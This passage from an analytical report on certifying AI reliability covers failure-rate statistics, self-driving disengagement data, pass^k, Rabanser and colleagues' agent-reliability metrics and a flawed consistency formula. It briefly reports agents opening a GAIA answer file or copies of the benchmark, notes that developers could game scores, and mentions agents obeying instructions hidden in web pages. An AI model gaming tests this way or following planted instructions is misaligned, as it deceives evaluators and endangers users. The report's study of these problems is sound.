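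Listing the tasks is not enough either, because people phrase the same request in different ways. A calculator can ignore the spaces in "17 + 25", but a language model may answer two versions of the same question differently. Zhao reports that Sclar and colleagues found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B when they changed only the format of prompts and not their meaning. That is an old model, and newer ones may be less sensitive, but a tester still cannot assume that one wording represents all the others. The tester needs to know which wordings people use and how often.

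An operational profile describes how often inputs occur in normal use, but an attacker keeps trying inputs until one works. A model that refuses 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests in ordinary traffic could still comply every time an attacker uses a particular trick. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate claim that needs its own tests.

The practical answer is to certify a system for a particular use. Zhao's example is a customer-support service that answers billing questions but cannot change anyone's account. The company can estimate the operational profile from its own records and specify in advance that giving inaccurate billing advice or disclosing private information counts as a serious failure. But the records may contain few cases from small groups of customers, such as speakers of a minority language, and privacy rules may limit how the records can be used. Certifying by use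 would also require many narrow certificates instead of one for each model, which would make a buyer's credit more expensive to run.

### Keeping the system the same

A test result applies to the system that was tested. For an AI service, that system includes the model's weights, the developer's hidden instructions, the filters, the documents the service searches and the software that decides which model receives a request. The developer can change any of these overnight. Zhao cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), who found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

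An update can cause failures even if it improves the model. In one of ISO/IEC's sample cases, a company builds a product on a commercial language model and always uses the latest version. Newer versions are generally better at the task, but some stop producing output in the format the company's software expects, and the product breaks. The company doesn't know when the next change is coming, but it can count past breakages to estimate how often they happen, which would be a useful reliability figure.

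Mishra and colleagues describe AI systems as "better than new" repairable systems, since developers intend each version to outperform the last, but this is too optimistic as a basis for a certificate. Littlewood and Strigini warned that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without trouble, which a developer that updates its model every few weeks never does.

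Pan and colleagues would treat every change as a repair and retest the affected parts. In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace which functions depend on an altered line of code. Retraining can alter numbers throughout a model, so it is much harder to know which parts don't need retesting. Freezing the model would avoid this problem, but people's language and needs change, and a model that was once accurate may misclassify new slang.

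### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose that a scheme solves all of these problems and the system passes n independent trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

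p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing AI agents, uses it to calculate that showing the chance of damage is below 1 per cent takes a few hundred runs for each condition. Each extra nine in the claimed reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, requires ten times as many runs. The last column of the table assumes an expert spends five minutes checking each result.

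| Claimed success rate | Trials needed with no failures | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |
| 99.999% | 299,572 | 25,000 hours |

The bottom row would keep one person busy for about 14 years.

These are the best cases, because each failure makes the test longer. Testing a claim of 99.9 per cent takes about 4,700 trials if one failure is allowed and about 6,300 if two are. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives exact figures for a looser claim, that a simulated robot fails less than 5 per cent of the time. Showing this at 90 per cent confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 306 with ten.

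A system can also meet the claim and still be unlikely to pass. To have a 90 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, it must fail only about once in 28,000 trials, which is nearly 30 times better than the claim. A strict test with few trials will therefore reject many systems that meet the claim.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent, and failures of AI systems often cluster. A model that misunderstands a customer's first message will probably get the next few answers wrong as well, and a faulty document will mislead everyone who asks about it. A standard approximation for the number of independent trials that a clustered test is worth is

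n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of answers in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose a tester collects 3,000 answers from 300 conversations of ten answers each, and ρ is 0.5. The test is worth only about 545 independent trials. Even if all the answers are good, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.55 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

Clustering also makes it less effective to have several systems check each other. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, a majority vote goes wrong only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some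 inputs are harder than others, so even separately written programs will tend to fail on the same ones. AI systems built on the same model have even more in common, and Pan and colleagues cite recent evidence that they often fail together. A developer that adds an AI checker to its product should therefore test the combination rather than multiply the two failure rates.

### The limits for very high reliability

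Reliability requirements for aircraft software can be too strict to verify by testing. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a requirement that a system have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take, on average, about 1.1 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A requirement this strict can be reasonable for a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even with a rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

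Both papers examined a possible shortcut, which is to plot how the failure rate falls as engineers find and fix bugs, and then extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in a real command and control system. Its total test time was 22 times the mean time to failure it had achieved after 40 failures and repairs, and 70 times after 130.

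Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. On their assumptions, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and about a one in a thousand chance of running another million. An observer can justify more confidence only by starting with a stronger belief that the system is reliable, and that belief needs its own evidence.

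A developer's good record provides less of this evidence than one might expect. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that it will do so again as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the estimate is 92 per cent, far too low for an aircraft. It also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, but AI developers advertise each new model as different from earlier ones.

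Most AI products don't need to be as reliable as an aircraft, and Butler and Finelli's result depends partly on speed. Their flight software received ten inputs a second. They calculated that a system used once a month and testable in a tenth of a second could be tested against the same requirement in about 16 days. AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so the computing time for 300,000 short trials is rarely the main obstacle. It is much harder to judge the results, choose realistic inputs and finish before the next update. Developers can probably show 99.9 per cent reliability on a narrow task, but they can't show by testing alone that a model will help with a nerve agent less than once in a billion conversations.

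### Self-driving cars, the closest case

Classical methods have come closest to working for self-driving cars. California requires companies that test these cars on its public roads to report every disengagement, in which the car leaves autonomous mode and the human driver takes over. They also report how far each car drives. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analysed these reports from December 2017 to November 2019 for the four companies with extensive testing.

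| Company | Vehicles | Miles driven | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Best-fitting standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,000 | 224 | 0.083 | Gompertz |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279,000 | 154 | 0.120 | Gompertz |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 | Weibull |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 | Musa-Okumoto |

Hong and colleagues assumed that the expected number of disengagements for a car on day t is

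λ₀(t)·x(t)

where x(t) is the distance it drives that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the rate per thousand miles. If the software improves, λ₀(t) falls. They tried three standard models of how it might fall. In the Gompertz and Weibull models, the total number of disengagements levels off at a ceiling, as if the software had a limited stock of faults. In the Musa-Okumoto model, the total grows more and more slowly but never stops.

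In the best model for Zoox, the rate was constant, so the formula at the start of this section applies with miles in place of hours. At 0.593 disengagements per 1,000 miles, a car had about a 55 per cent chance of driving 1,000 miles without one. The other three companies' estimated rates fell over the two years, from about 0.1 to 0.05 for Waymo, from 0.2 to 0.05 for Cruise, and from about 10 to 0.1 for Pony AI. However, all of Pony AI's early disengagements came from two cars that were driving very little, and none of the three models fitted its record well.

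The models often scored almost the same. Hong and colleagues compared them using AIC, a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. Statisticians usually ignore AIC differences of less than about 2, and for Waymo the Gompertz model beat the Musa-Okumoto model by 0.08. Two years of data from 123 cars therefore could not show whether Waymo's disengagements would eventually stop or continue indefinitely. A more flexible curve fitted much better than either model, but that kind of curve gives little basis for predicting future disengagements.

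Pan and colleagues, including Hong, reanalysed the same records in 2026 with a simpler monthly model. They allowed for monthly counts varying more than chance would explain, which makes the estimates less certain. Cruise's rate still fell by about 7 per cent a month and Pony AI's by about 14 per cent, but Waymo's apparent fall of 2 per cent a month was no longer distinguishable from zero. The monthly model ignores differences between individual cars, so it isn't clearly the better analysis. If a tax credit had required evidence that Waymo's cars were becoming more reliable, whether Waymo qualified would have depended on the choice of model.

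A disengagement is also only a rough substitute for a failure. The car's software can start one, or the driver can take over because continuing seems unsafe. A nervous driver will produce more disengagements than a relaxed one in the same car, and a dangerous manoeuvre that the driver fails to notice produces none. Cruise and Zoox tested in San Francisco, so their figures partly reflect difficult streets, and the data did not include speed or type of road. If money depended on the count, a company could lower it by choosing easier routes, or by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, even though waiting would make testing more dangerous.

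### Newer statistical methods

Researchers have recently tried to state more carefully what tests of a learned system can show. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues group tasks into domains and subdomains, such as coding and coding in Python, so that results in one subdomain inform estimates for related ones. They then weight the results by how often a user needs each kind of task. They start with a range of plausible beliefs about the failure rate, rather than a single one, and report the range of conclusions that follows. This range shows uncertainty that a single score would leave out, which is particularly useful when there is little data. But their method treats every task as a new session with no memory of earlier ones, so they say it doesn't suit agents, whose earlier actions affect what happens later.

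*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops statistical limits on the probability that an agent completes a dangerous multi-step task within a given number of attempts. According to the paper, these limits hold only under modelling assumptions that audits don't test, and changing those assumptions can substantially change the permitted number of attempts.

Some new methods also use "reliability" to mean something else. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) asks a system the same question several times and certifies how far a user can trust its most frequent answer. This is useful for someone who can ask repeatedly, but it doesn't give the probability that a single answer is right, which is what most buyers would take "reliability level" to mean.

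Zhao's billing-service example shows what a usable claim might look like. The claim specifies the customers, the version of the service and the failures that count, and requires the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of serious failures to be below 2.5 per cent of conversations. In an invented result, serious failures occur in 1.8 per cent of conversations but the upper bound is 2.9 per cent, so the service doesn't qualify. The claim also has an expiry date and a list of changes that would require a new test. Zhao has not yet tried the whole procedure on a real service.

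Better formulas cannot make up for missing records. The car study was possible because companies had to report miles as well as disengagements. Pan and colleagues found no comparable public records for AI agents, only collections of incidents that don't record how many tasks the agents attempted. Nobody can calculate a failure rate without that number. A government could make such reporting a condition of a safety incentive, as California did for testing cars on public roads.

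## Measuring the reliability of AI agents

Suppose an airline tests two agents on refund requests, and each gets 90 per cent of them right. The first always fails on the same tenth of requests, those for tickets paid for in two currencies. The second has a 10 per cent chance of failing each time it handles a request. If the airline repeats every request five times, the first agent will succeed all five times on 90 per cent of them. The second will do so on about 59 per cent, because 0.9⁵ is about 0.59.

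A benchmark that runs each task once and reports the average would give these agents the same score. The airline would probably prefer the first agent, because it could send two-currency requests to its staff and leave the rest to the agent. With the second agent, the airline would have to check every request.

### Succeeding every time

The usual way to separate the two agents is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, made it popular. If there are T tasks and the agent has a chance p_t of succeeding at task t, then

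pass^k = (1/T) Σ p_t^k

Testers don't know p_t, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c_t. Their estimate for the task is C(c_t, k)/C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With five runs and k = 5, the average across tasks is the share of tasks that the agent solved every time.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On pass@5, the randomly failing agent scores almost 100 per cent, while the other agent stays at 90. That ranking makes sense for writing code, where a program can test the attempts and keep one that works, but not for issuing refunds, because the airline can't easily take back the wrong ones.

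An agent with average accuracy a has a pass^k between a^k, if it is equally likely to fail on every task, and a, if it always fails on the same tasks. Real agents fall in between. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, GPT-5.2 succeeds on 68 per cent of single attempts. If it had the same chance on every task, its pass^3 would be 31 per cent, but the measured figure is 53 per cent, so many of its failures are concentrated on particular tasks. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites τ-bench results in which agents that succeed on 60 per cent of single attempts may be consistent on only 25 per cent over repeated trials.

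### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

pass^k covers only repetition under identical conditions. The fullest attempt at a broader measure is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They accept that the engineering definition in the previous section needs an agreed notion of failure, a known mix of tasks and stated operating conditions, and that agents have none of these yet. So they don't estimate a probability of failure-free operation. They looked for the concerns that recur in standards for aviation, nuclear power, cars and industrial plants, and turned them into behaviour that a tester can measure now.

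The result is four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Predictability means that an agent's confidence is a good guide to its success. Safety here means only that the agent follows its operating rules and that its mistakes do limited damage.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded |
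| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often they use each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average number of edits needed to turn one run's steps into another's, divided by the length of the longer run |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and so on |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
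| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool names change |
| Robustness | Prompts | The same ratio when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success, 0 for failure |
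| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, among tasks that had one |

One metric for actions compares the mix of actions across runs, and the other compares their order. Suppose a refund agent finds the booking, verifies the customer's identity, checks the policy and pays. On another run, it takes the same four steps but checks the policy before verifying the identity. The mix of actions is identical, so the mix metric is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of four steps, so the order metric is 0.5. The difference matters to an auditor who has to confirm that the agent always verifies identity before checking the policy.

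Rabanser and colleagues combine the metrics in stages. Consistency is the average of the outcome score, the action score (itself the average of mix and order) and the resource score. Robustness is the average of its three ratios, and predictability is the Brier score alone. The overall reliability score is

R = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

so the Brier score counts for a third of the total and outcome consistency for only a ninth.

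They leave safety out on purpose. An agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1 per cent would look excellent in any average, so they report safety separately and want users to treat it as a hard limit. This is sensible, but their safety score has the same weakness. It equals

1 − (chance of a violation) × (average severity of violations)

with severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a violation of the worst kind in 1 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a trivial one in 4 per cent. A scheme that wanted a hard limit would have to count the severe violations directly.

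### How the tests work and what they found

Each agent attempted two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, leaving 26 usable.

In the paper's protocol, the testers ran each task five times. They set the model's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero where the model allowed it. They also reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed the format of data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older model, judged from the records which rules the agent had broken.

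The paper covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and finds that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. It had no results for Claude Opus 4.8, so it leaves out the strongest models now on sale.

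The scores below come from Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google and Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
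| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

The apparent size of the lag depends on the scale. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, the failure rate on GAIA fell by 61 per cent, while the gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 shrank by 38 per cent. On τ-bench, the two fell by nearly the same amount, 53 and 50 per cent. Consistency, however, improved only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.75 on GAIA and from 0.75 to 0.78 on τ-bench.

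The individual metrics are more informative than the total. Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their costs varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did much worse when the tester reworded the request. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that on GAIA a slightly different reading can lead an agent to a completely different web search, while τ-bench leaves it few ways to go wrong.

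Calibration has improved, particularly in Claude models, but newer agents are not always better at predicting which tasks they will fail. An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time and reports 80 per cent confidence on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores do not help a person decide which answers to check. For most models on τ-bench, discarding the least confident answers raised accuracy no more than discarding answers at random. Recent models broke rules less often, and the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

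### The error in the consistency formula

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, had a mistake in its formula for outcome consistency. Princeton University's *Methodology* gives the original version. For a task with K runs, of which a share p̂ succeeded, the score was

1 − s² / (p̂(1 − p̂))

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Here s² is the sample variance, the sum of squared differences from the average divided by K − 1.

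If an agent solves a task in three of five runs, its average is 0.6, so each success differs from the average by 0.4 and each failure by 0.6. The squared differences add up to 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.2, and dividing by four gives a variance of 0.3. Dividing the variance by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 gives a ratio of 1.25, so the score is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25.

If the agent solves the task four times in five, the squared differences add up to 0.8, the variance is 0.2 and the denominator is 0.16. The ratio is again 1.25, because for pass-or-fail results the squared differences always sum to K·p̂(1 − p̂), which makes the ratio K/(K − 1) whatever p̂ is. The program then replaced negative scores with zero, so the metric could take only two values for each task and overall measured the share of tasks on which all runs agreed.

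| Successes in five runs | Original formula | Original score after clipping | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.04 |

Four outside readers noticed the problem independently, and the final paper uses (2p̂ − 1)². The tracker's account puts the error down to the sample variance, which divides by K − 1 where it should have divided by K. That can't be the whole explanation. Dividing by K makes the variance exactly p̂(1 − p̂), so with the old denominator the ratio would be 1 and every mixed task would still score zero. The change that matters is in the denominator, which is now 0.25, the largest variance that pass-or-fail results can have:

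1 − p̂(1 − p̂)/0.25 = (2p̂ − 1)²

The new denominator also changes what the metric measures. The old one was meant to remove the effect of the success rate, so that capability would not affect the score. With the new one, an agent that fails at random scores higher as it gets more accurate. It scores 0.04 if its success rate on each task is 60 per cent, and 0.64 if that rate is 90 per cent.

Before the correction, Princeton University's *Benchmark* page showed outcome consistency scores from 0.31 to 0.77 for 13 agents on the 26 τ-bench tasks. Every score matches a whole number of tasks divided by 26, as expected if the metric counted the tasks on which all of an agent's runs had the same outcome. Claude 3.5 Haiku's 0.423, for instance, is 11/26. The new formula would have scored the same runs between 0.45 and 0.63, depending on how they split between success and failure on the other 15 tasks.

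On GAIA, the range was 0.52 to 0.72 in Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* and is now 0.58 to 0.84. But new models have been added to the list since then, and the researchers have also blocked several ways for agents to find the answers. The answer file had been in a directory the agents could open, and some agents had gone straight to websites that host copies of GAIA. Agents had also been failing every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing.

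The corrected τ-bench scores also appear to be based on fewer runs. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5 per cent, which matches 62 successes out of 78, or three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs would give 130 results, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to 79.5 per cent. The accuracies of five other models also fit three runs but not five. With three runs, GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.829 corresponds to 21 unanimous tasks and five mixed ones. The original formula would have given 0.81, so the new formula adds only about 0.02 for this model. Using fewer runs can raise outcome consistency more, because an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time gives the same result in all of three runs 73 per cent of the time, but in all of five only 59 per cent.

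**Effect on credits.** Suppose buyers had received a 10 per cent credit for agents with an outcome consistency of at least 0.6. One developer's agent gets the same result in every run on 13 tasks and succeeds four times in five on the other 13. Another's gets the same result in every run on 17 tasks and succeeds three times in five on the other nine. The original formula gives them 0.50 and 0.65, and the corrected one gives them 0.68 and 0.67. The first agent is slightly more consistent on the corrected measure, but the denominator in the original formula would have disqualified it, and its customers would have lost $5 million in credits on $50 million of sales.

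The overall score would have shifted much less, since outcome consistency is only a ninth of it. Even so, anyone running a scheme that pays on a formula should specify the exact version, publish the results of individual runs, and state in advance what happens to past payments when someone finds a mistake. Scores from an old version can stay online. An August 2026 copy of Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for all 50 τ-bench tasks still shows outcome scores in multiples of 1/50, which suggests that nobody had updated it.

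The corrected formula can reward failure and penalize improvement, which would cause trouble if money depended on it. An agent that solves a hard task once in five attempts scores 0.36, and could raise its score to 1 by never solving the task. Improving from no successes to three in five lowers the score from 1 to 0.04. pass^k doesn't have these problems, because a higher chance of success never lowers it.

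The other feature is that fewer runs produce higher scores. If the true chance of success on a task is p, the expected score is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

A coin-flipping agent should score zero, but its expected score is 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three. Rabanser and colleagues describe the runs they observed rather than estimate an underlying rate, which is reasonable for research. But a developer applying for a credit would ask for fewer runs to raise the score, unless the rules fixed the number.

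### Whether reliability is separate from capability

A natural objection to measuring reliability and paying for it is that agents will become reliable anyway as they become more capable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it is also perfectly calibrated if it always expresses certainty.

Rabanser and colleagues agree about the limit but say that current agents are far from it, and that agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. For example, their data on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA include two agents with accuracies of 33 and 34 per cent and the same outcome consistency, 0.58. When tools failed, one kept only 62 per cent of its accuracy and the other kept all of it.

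In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course for that. They concede that a linear extrapolation of their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

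For repeated success, the distinction fades as accuracy rises. Two agents with 90 per cent accuracy can differ by up to 31 points on pass^5, as in the airline example, but the largest possible difference is about 4 points at 99 per cent accuracy and 0.4 points at 99.9 per cent. The objection therefore gets stronger well before accuracy reaches 100 per cent. On the two benchmarks in the table above, however, the best accuracies are around 80 per cent, where pass^5 can range from 33 to 80 per cent.

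The overall score is less independent of capability than the paper suggests. Across the tracker's 15 agents, the rank correlation with accuracy is about 88 per cent for overall reliability, 90 per cent for predictability and 58 per cent for consistency. The reason is the Brier score, which improves when a model becomes more accurate even if its calibration stays the same. By the standard that Ren and colleagues applied to safety benchmarks, a credit tied to the overall score would largely reward developers for making better models, which they already want to do. Consistency is a better candidate for a subsidy, though these correlations are rough because they cover only 15 agents.

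A high reliability score doesn't guarantee that an agent is useful either. According to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model solves only 20.5 per cent of the tasks but scores 0.74 for consistency and 0.98 for robustness. Its overall score is 0.70, close to the 0.72 of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solves almost three times as many tasks. A program that failed every task and always reported zero confidence would score a perfect 1 for both outcome consistency and predictability. Any reward for reliability would therefore also need a minimum accuracy requirement.

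### Objections to the measurements

Consistency isn't always desirable. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be a poor one, and an agent that can try several routes may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weights or drop the dimensions they don't want.

That flexibility suits a buyer, but a financial incentive scheme couldn't let applicants choose their own weights, because the choice can change which model ranks higher. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.79 to 0.78 with equal weights. If consistency counted for half and the other dimensions for a quarter each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would win by 0.77 to 0.74. A public review of the preprint on PREreview says the paper offers no principled way to choose weights for a particular use. It also suggests checking whether some metrics overlap, since overlapping metrics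 would count the same property twice.

The benchmarks are also narrow. Neither covers medicine or law, and 26 airline tasks are too few for fine distinctions, given the number of trials a strong claim requires (see the previous section). Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and call their framework a starting point. They deliberately exclude attacks from it, so an agent could score well on all twelve metrics and still obey instructions that a criminal has hidden in a web page. Zhao's advice to treat security as a separate claim applies here too.

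The results apply to a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and organises its steps. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models and found that changing only the scaffold could change one model's accuracy by 28 percentage points. That is more than the difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same benchmark. A certificate for GPT-5.5 would therefore be of little use unless it named the scaffold.

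Two other choices could bias the scores. Setting the temperature to zero removes much of the randomness that customers may experience, so the consistency figures may be too favourable. The confidence figures come from asking the agent how confident it is, and PREreview points out that the wording of the question can influence the answer. The researchers defend asking as the only practical method for most customers, who have no access to a model's internal probabilities. If money were at stake, a developer could train a model to report its confidence in whatever way scored best. The Brier score offers some protection, because an agent does best on it by reporting its true chance of success.

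### Task length and other measures

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, takes a different approach. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often an AI agent completes the same ones. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time that a person needs, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b measures how steeply success falls. METR calls h the 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which the curve reaches 80 per cent, which is h·4^(−1/b).

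Models can rank differently at the two thresholds. In late 2025, METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. At 80 per cent, Codex-Max was ahead, with 32 minutes to Opus's 27. These figures imply that Codex-Max was more likely to succeed at tasks shorter than about 46 minutes and Opus at longer ones. The estimates are imprecise, however. The range for Opus at 50 per cent ran from under 2 hours to more than 20, so the 5-minute difference at 80 per cent may be noise. Newer models are harder to measure because METR has few tasks long enough to test them. In February 2026 it first put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a range of 6 to 98.

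An 80 per cent horizon is an average over tasks of similar length rather than a measure of reliability. The two airline agents at the start of this section would have the same horizon at every threshold if both sorts of failure were spread evenly over short and long tasks. METR's measure is more useful for deciding how large a job to give an agent than for deciding whether to leave it unsupervised.

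Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than the agent's inconsistency on the same task. This is a good check on whether a benchmark result was luck, but a poor basis for a reward. An agent with a 99 per cent chance of success on every task scores zero, because its success rate doesn't vary between tasks.

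Some invented agents make the disagreements easier to see. The figures use true success rates, as if each agent had unlimited runs.

| Agent | Accuracy | pass^5 | pass@5 | Outcome consistency | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 90% of tasks, never the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | 59% | Almost 100% | 0.64 | 0 |
| 95% chance on every task | 95% | 77% | Almost 100% | 0.81 | 0 |
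| Always solves 40% of tasks, never the rest | 40% | 40% | 40% | 1.00 | 1 |

The third agent ranks highest on accuracy, while the first ranks highest on pass^5. Outcome consistency and the intraclass correlation can't distinguish the first agent from the last, even though the last fails most of its tasks.

Real systems also rank differently on reliability than on accuracy. On CAR-bench, GPT-5.2 comes first for single attempts, with 68 per cent against 67 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 65 for GPT-5. On pass^3 it drops to third with 53 per cent, behind Claude Opus 4.6 with 58 and GPT-5 with 54. In the Princeton results, Gemini 3.5 Flash is more accurate than GPT-5.5 on both τ-bench and GAIA. It is also more reliable on GAIA, but GPT-5.5 is more reliable on τ-bench. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* tests 18 models on office tasks. GPT-5.5 comes first,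 succeeding in all five attempts on 52 per cent of the tasks. Toloka sells testing services, so it has an interest in finding that agents need more testing, but it never published the test cases online, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

Pass^k on tasks like the customer's own is probably the best single measure of these for a buyer's credit. It rises with accuracy, falls with random failure, and can be measured without the model's weights or the agent's self-assessment. It doesn't cover reworded requests, broken tools or severe mistakes, so a scheme would have to test those separately. The choice of k should depend on the use, because an agent that answers one question for each customer needs a smaller k than one that must complete twenty payments in a row without supervision.

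## How standards bodies define and assess AI reliability

A buyer's credit that relied on pass^k would need fixed rules for choosing the tasks, the number of runs and what counts as success. Governments usually leave such rules to standards bodies. The most important ones for AI are ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint AI subcommittee. They have published definitions of AI reliability and guidance on evaluating it, but no reliability test with a pass mark.

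### How ISO makes a standard

An international standard goes through six stages at ISO:

1. **Proposal.** Members of the relevant committee, which are national standards bodies, vote for three months on whether to start. A simple majority of the participating members must approve, and at least five must nominate experts.
2. **Preparation.** A working group writes one working draft after another until its experts agree. They act as individuals and don't represent their countries.
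3. **Committee.** The participating members comment and vote on a committee draft, again repeatedly if necessary.
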